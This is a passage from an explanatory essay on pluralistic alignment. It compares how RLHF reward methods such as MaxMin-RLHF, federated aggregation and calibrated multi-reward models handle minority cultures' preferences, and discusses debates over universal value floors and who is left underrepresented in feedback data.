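| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward even though most people prefer X. If a clumsy version of X replaces Z, X wins easily. A language model usually writes the candidate responses, so a culture's influence depends partly on how many versions of its preferred answer the model produces. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though someone must decide which responses count as similar.

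The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. This can help a minority when a compromise exists, but it hurts a minority whose preferred answer is distinctive, because everyone else ranks that answer low and pulls down its average.

The rule also gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grants costs 80% of users 1 unit of benefit each and gives the other 20% 20 units each, the average gain is 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving the grants out. A minority's religious dietary rules could disappear from cooking advice in the same way.

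If each annotator makes only one choice, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50–50 result as one split between groups with strong opposing preferences. Collecting more comparisons of this kind won't distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the different types of voter. Recording how long people take to choose could also show how strongly they feel.

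Developers can at least find out where annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of one. They tested them on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labeling which was which. A similar drop after pooling two countries' feedback would be a sign that their annotators disagree in ways a single score doesn't show.

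### Protecting the worst-off group

One alternative works like group DRO, but with feedback instead of training text. It gives each group its own reward and trains the assistant to serve the least satisfied group as well as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *MaxMin-RLHF*. The assistant maximises

[min over groups *u* of *R*ᵤ(π)] − β × D(π, π₀),

where *R*ᵤ is the average reward that group *u* gives the assistant's responses. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains the models on their assigned annotators, and repeats.

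To show why one reward isn't enough, the researchers had GPT-4 play annotators with two different sets of preferences and varied the size of the groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a two-to-one imbalance was enough to make the single reward model useless for the minority. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, with the max-min method and with a single reward from the ten-to-one data. When GPT-4 judged by the minority's preferences, the max-min version beat the original model 60% of the time and the single-reward version beat it 45% of the time. When it judged by the majority's preferences, the rates were 57.5% and 55.1%. Each rate comes from only 50 prompts,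 so it could easily be off by several points, but two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern for the minority.

As with group DRO, the best answer without a cue in the two-culture example is 50% yes, assuming there is no penalty and each group's two scores average zero. The second assumption matters because Bradley–Terry data determine only the gap between a group's scores. Adding 1 to both of B's scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it would make B look better off and move the best answer from 50% yes to 14%. A developer has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups because the data don't determine it.

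Max-min training works best when one response can please everyone. In another test, 80% of annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. An answer to a moral question often can't satisfy both sides. Max-min training then produces a compromise, which may come close to Overton pluralism if the best compromise is to explain several views. It doesn't aim to match a population's proportions or let users choose a perspective. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

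Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tried a softer version in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They treated each country in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys as a group and trained a small Gemma model to predict how "a typical group" would answer. If the countries' rewards differ enough, the method combines them as

log[(1/*G*) Σ exp(α_g *r*_g)],

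where *G* is the number of countries. A country's weight, α_g, is proportional to exp[(1 − *h*_g)/0.1], where *h*_g is its past score, so countries that the model has served badly get more weight. If the rewards are already similar, the method uses a plain average.

The results give little support to the researchers' claim that adaptive weighting helps the worst-served countries. When the model predicted percentages, adaptive weights and plain averaging gave nearly identical scores. The main fairness measures were around 0.99, well above the 0.9 at which the method switches to plain averaging, so it may hardly have used the adaptive weights. When the model ranked the answers, the best-performing reward raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.47 to 0.45.

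The prompts also never named a country, so even a perfect set of weights could produce only one compromise distribution for the whole world. This kind of distributional pluralism represents an average country that doesn't exist, and it gives users no way to ask for the views of a particular country.

### Several rewards that reproduce the split

Max-min training still ends with one assistant. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward models and give each a weight. For any two responses, the combined weight of the reward models that favour X should equal the share of annotators who do. In symbols, the predicted share is

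Σⱼ αⱼ × 1[*r*ⱼ(X) > *r*ⱼ(Y)],

where αⱼ is the weight of reward model *j* and the bracket counts as 1 when that model scores X higher and 0 otherwise. For a 60–40 split, one reward model with a weight of 0.6 could favour X and another with a weight of 0.4 could favour Y.

The researchers proved that, for some constant C, at most C/ε reward models are needed to reach an average squared error of ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, training each to correct the errors that remain. On four preference datasets, two to four reward models usually predicted how annotators split better than any single model that always backs one side. That is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60–40 split by setting the gap between the two responses' rewards at 0.405.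 The advantage of several reward models is that each can be used to train an assistant with a consistent point of view.

A developer could use these assistants for Overton pluralism by showing all their answers, for steerable pluralism by letting the user pick one, or for distributional pluralism by choosing one at random according to the weights. The researchers ranked sample responses with their reward models but didn't train the assistants, so nobody knows how well this would work in practice.

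The method doesn't require information about who the annotators are, which protects their privacy and avoids fixed categories. But different combinations of viewpoints can produce the same split, so the reward models may not match any real culture. A user who asks for culture B's perspective might get a mixture of opinions that nobody in B holds.

Filtering out extreme views could also harm small cultures. The researchers show how to do this without losing much accuracy, by removing reward models whose preferences differ from annotators' answers unusually often. In the two-culture example, a reward model that favours "yes" differs from 74% of the pooled annotators, compared with 26% for one that favours "no". If B differed this much on most questions, this filter could remove B's majority view.

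### Keeping every acceptable answer

Comparisons force annotators to choose a winner, even when they would accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, and three people judged the responses to each one. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

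Chua and colleagues argue that future training methods should preserve every response that is acceptable from some legitimate cultural, historical or other point of view, even if it isn't the most popular. They don't propose a method for doing so, and their data can't identify all such responses directly. As an indicator, they counted the responses that at least two of the three raters accepted, meaning those for which

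*A*(*y*) ≥ 2/3,

where *A*(*y*) is the share of raters who accept response *y*. For 85 of 107 prompts, or 79%, at least one response besides the winner met this standard. Picking single winners also distorted the overall picture. The first response won on 57 prompts and the third on only 14, but a majority accepted the first on 79 prompts and the third on 73.

The 79% figure reflects the raters' leniency more than cultural diversity. They accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers expressed a different outlook. On whether a private company should use Malay, for example, the winning response gave practical business advice, while another accepted response discussed the tension between national identity and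 office habits.

Keeping every valid answer would serve Overton pluralism, because the assistant could present several answers or treat any of them as good. It wouldn't reproduce how common each view is. In principle it would protect answers that only a minority accepts, but someone would have to decide which points of view are legitimate. A developer could avoid that decision by keeping only the answers that two-thirds of raters accept, but would then lose those minority answers. If B supplied a tenth of the raters, an answer that only they accepted would fall far short of two-thirds. Applying the two-thirds rule within each group would save that answer, but would also keep answers that everyone else finds offensive.

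### Whether every local norm should survive

Counting people's preferences more fairly may still preserve harmful ones. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers shouldn't aim to reproduce human preferences at all, because widely held values can harm the societies that hold them. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child can't be raised properly without physical punishment. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

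Their alternative is a common floor with four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An assistant should be as useful as possible without violating the other three. Above the floor, they want it to adapt freely to local conventions, such as how formal to be or which country's law applies. They also want it to adapt how it handles real trade-offs, such as how much weight to give family duty in career advice. But it shouldn't help someone arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

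Pluralists can accept limits too. Sorensen and colleagues, who defined the three kinds of pluralism, agree that some answers should be ruled out. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to set the limits before consulting people or as part of consulting them. A pluralist can object that the proposed floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment, presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan concede that the floor comes from a tradition, but reply that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion. For instance, a factual claim can be checked against reality and found wrong, however many people believe it.

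Another objection is that a floor written by developers is less legitimate than collected preferences, which at least give people a say. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that current feedback represents only the people the annotation budget happened to cover. They propose publishing the floor and the reasons for it, and letting affected communities challenge it.

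The pluralists' objections are strongest where the four standards give no clear answer. Physical punishment of children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, so the lawfulness standard doesn't exclude it. The competence standard might, since the practice is linked to developmental harm. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide which outcomes count, and a parent may care most about obedience. They also write that gender roles have no external benchmark. By their own test, that seems to leave many disputes about gender to local adaptation, yet they oppose reproducing a population's misogyny. A floor based on human rights would settle more of these cases, but it would rest openly on a moral position that someone would have to justify to people who reject it.

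Part of the conflict goes away if an assistant can report a norm without endorsing it. If someone asks about a place where most people condemn same-sex relationships, an accurate assistant has to say that they do, and a gay traveller may need to know. The assistant can say this without telling the traveller that the majority is right. Steerable pluralism requires the ability to report a group's norms. The harder dispute is about what the assistant should recommend when nobody has asked for a particular group's view.

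Even an agreed minimum standard takes local knowledge to apply. A rule against insulting religious groups may be the same everywhere, but a developer needs local annotators to recognise the insults. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* that safety training often concentrates on harms common in Western data. They had people write prompts in several languages to provoke harmful responses, and separated global harms from local ones. They then trained models to reduce both kinds of harm in six languages, with little loss of general ability.

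### Who disappears when countries are the groups

Methods that protect groups can protect only the groups that someone has defined or that the data reveal. Countries are the easiest to use because surveys already report results for them. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 29 studies that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Countries and regions were the most common reference for distributional pluralism. None of these studies tested Overton pluralism within a country or a smaller group, which would mean checking whether a model covers the range of views there.

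National averages can hide differences between groups within a country. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A single "Malaysian" reward would treat opinion as evenly split and lose these differences. When feedback is grouped by country, peoples such as the Kurds, who live across several countries, can be a minority in every group.

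The wording of a question can also exclude minorities' values. To evaluate the country models they trained for *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues asked people which response was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They had a good reason, since a small group of raters can't represent a nation. But a Muslim in India who answered this question honestly might choose a response that reflects Hindu values. The training data had a similar gap, because the researchers chose 100 survey respondents per country to match the population's mix of sex, age and education, but not of religion, ethnicity or region.

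Some countries barely appear in feedback data. Agarwal and colleagues note that PRISM, an international preference dataset, includes people from 75 countries, but over 40% of them are from the United States or Britain. Community Alignment, a larger dataset, covers five countries, only three of them non-Western. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't test their own models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe with local people because their recruitment service had too few participants there.

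Smaller groups would solve some of these problems but make the estimates less reliable. Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing people by age, gender and religion at once can leave very few respondents in each group. A model trained on so few answers may exaggerate differences that are due only to chance. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the problem earlier, by choosing which kinds of people to ask on a limited feedback budget. The choice depends on stated priorities about whose feedback most needs improving.

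Survey researchers have long interviewed more members of small groups than a random sample would include, then given each of those members less weight when calculating national figures. Developers could do the same with feedback. If B makes up 2% of users, they could collect 20% of their comparisons from B to learn its views well, but still give those views 2% of the weight in an answer meant to represent everyone.
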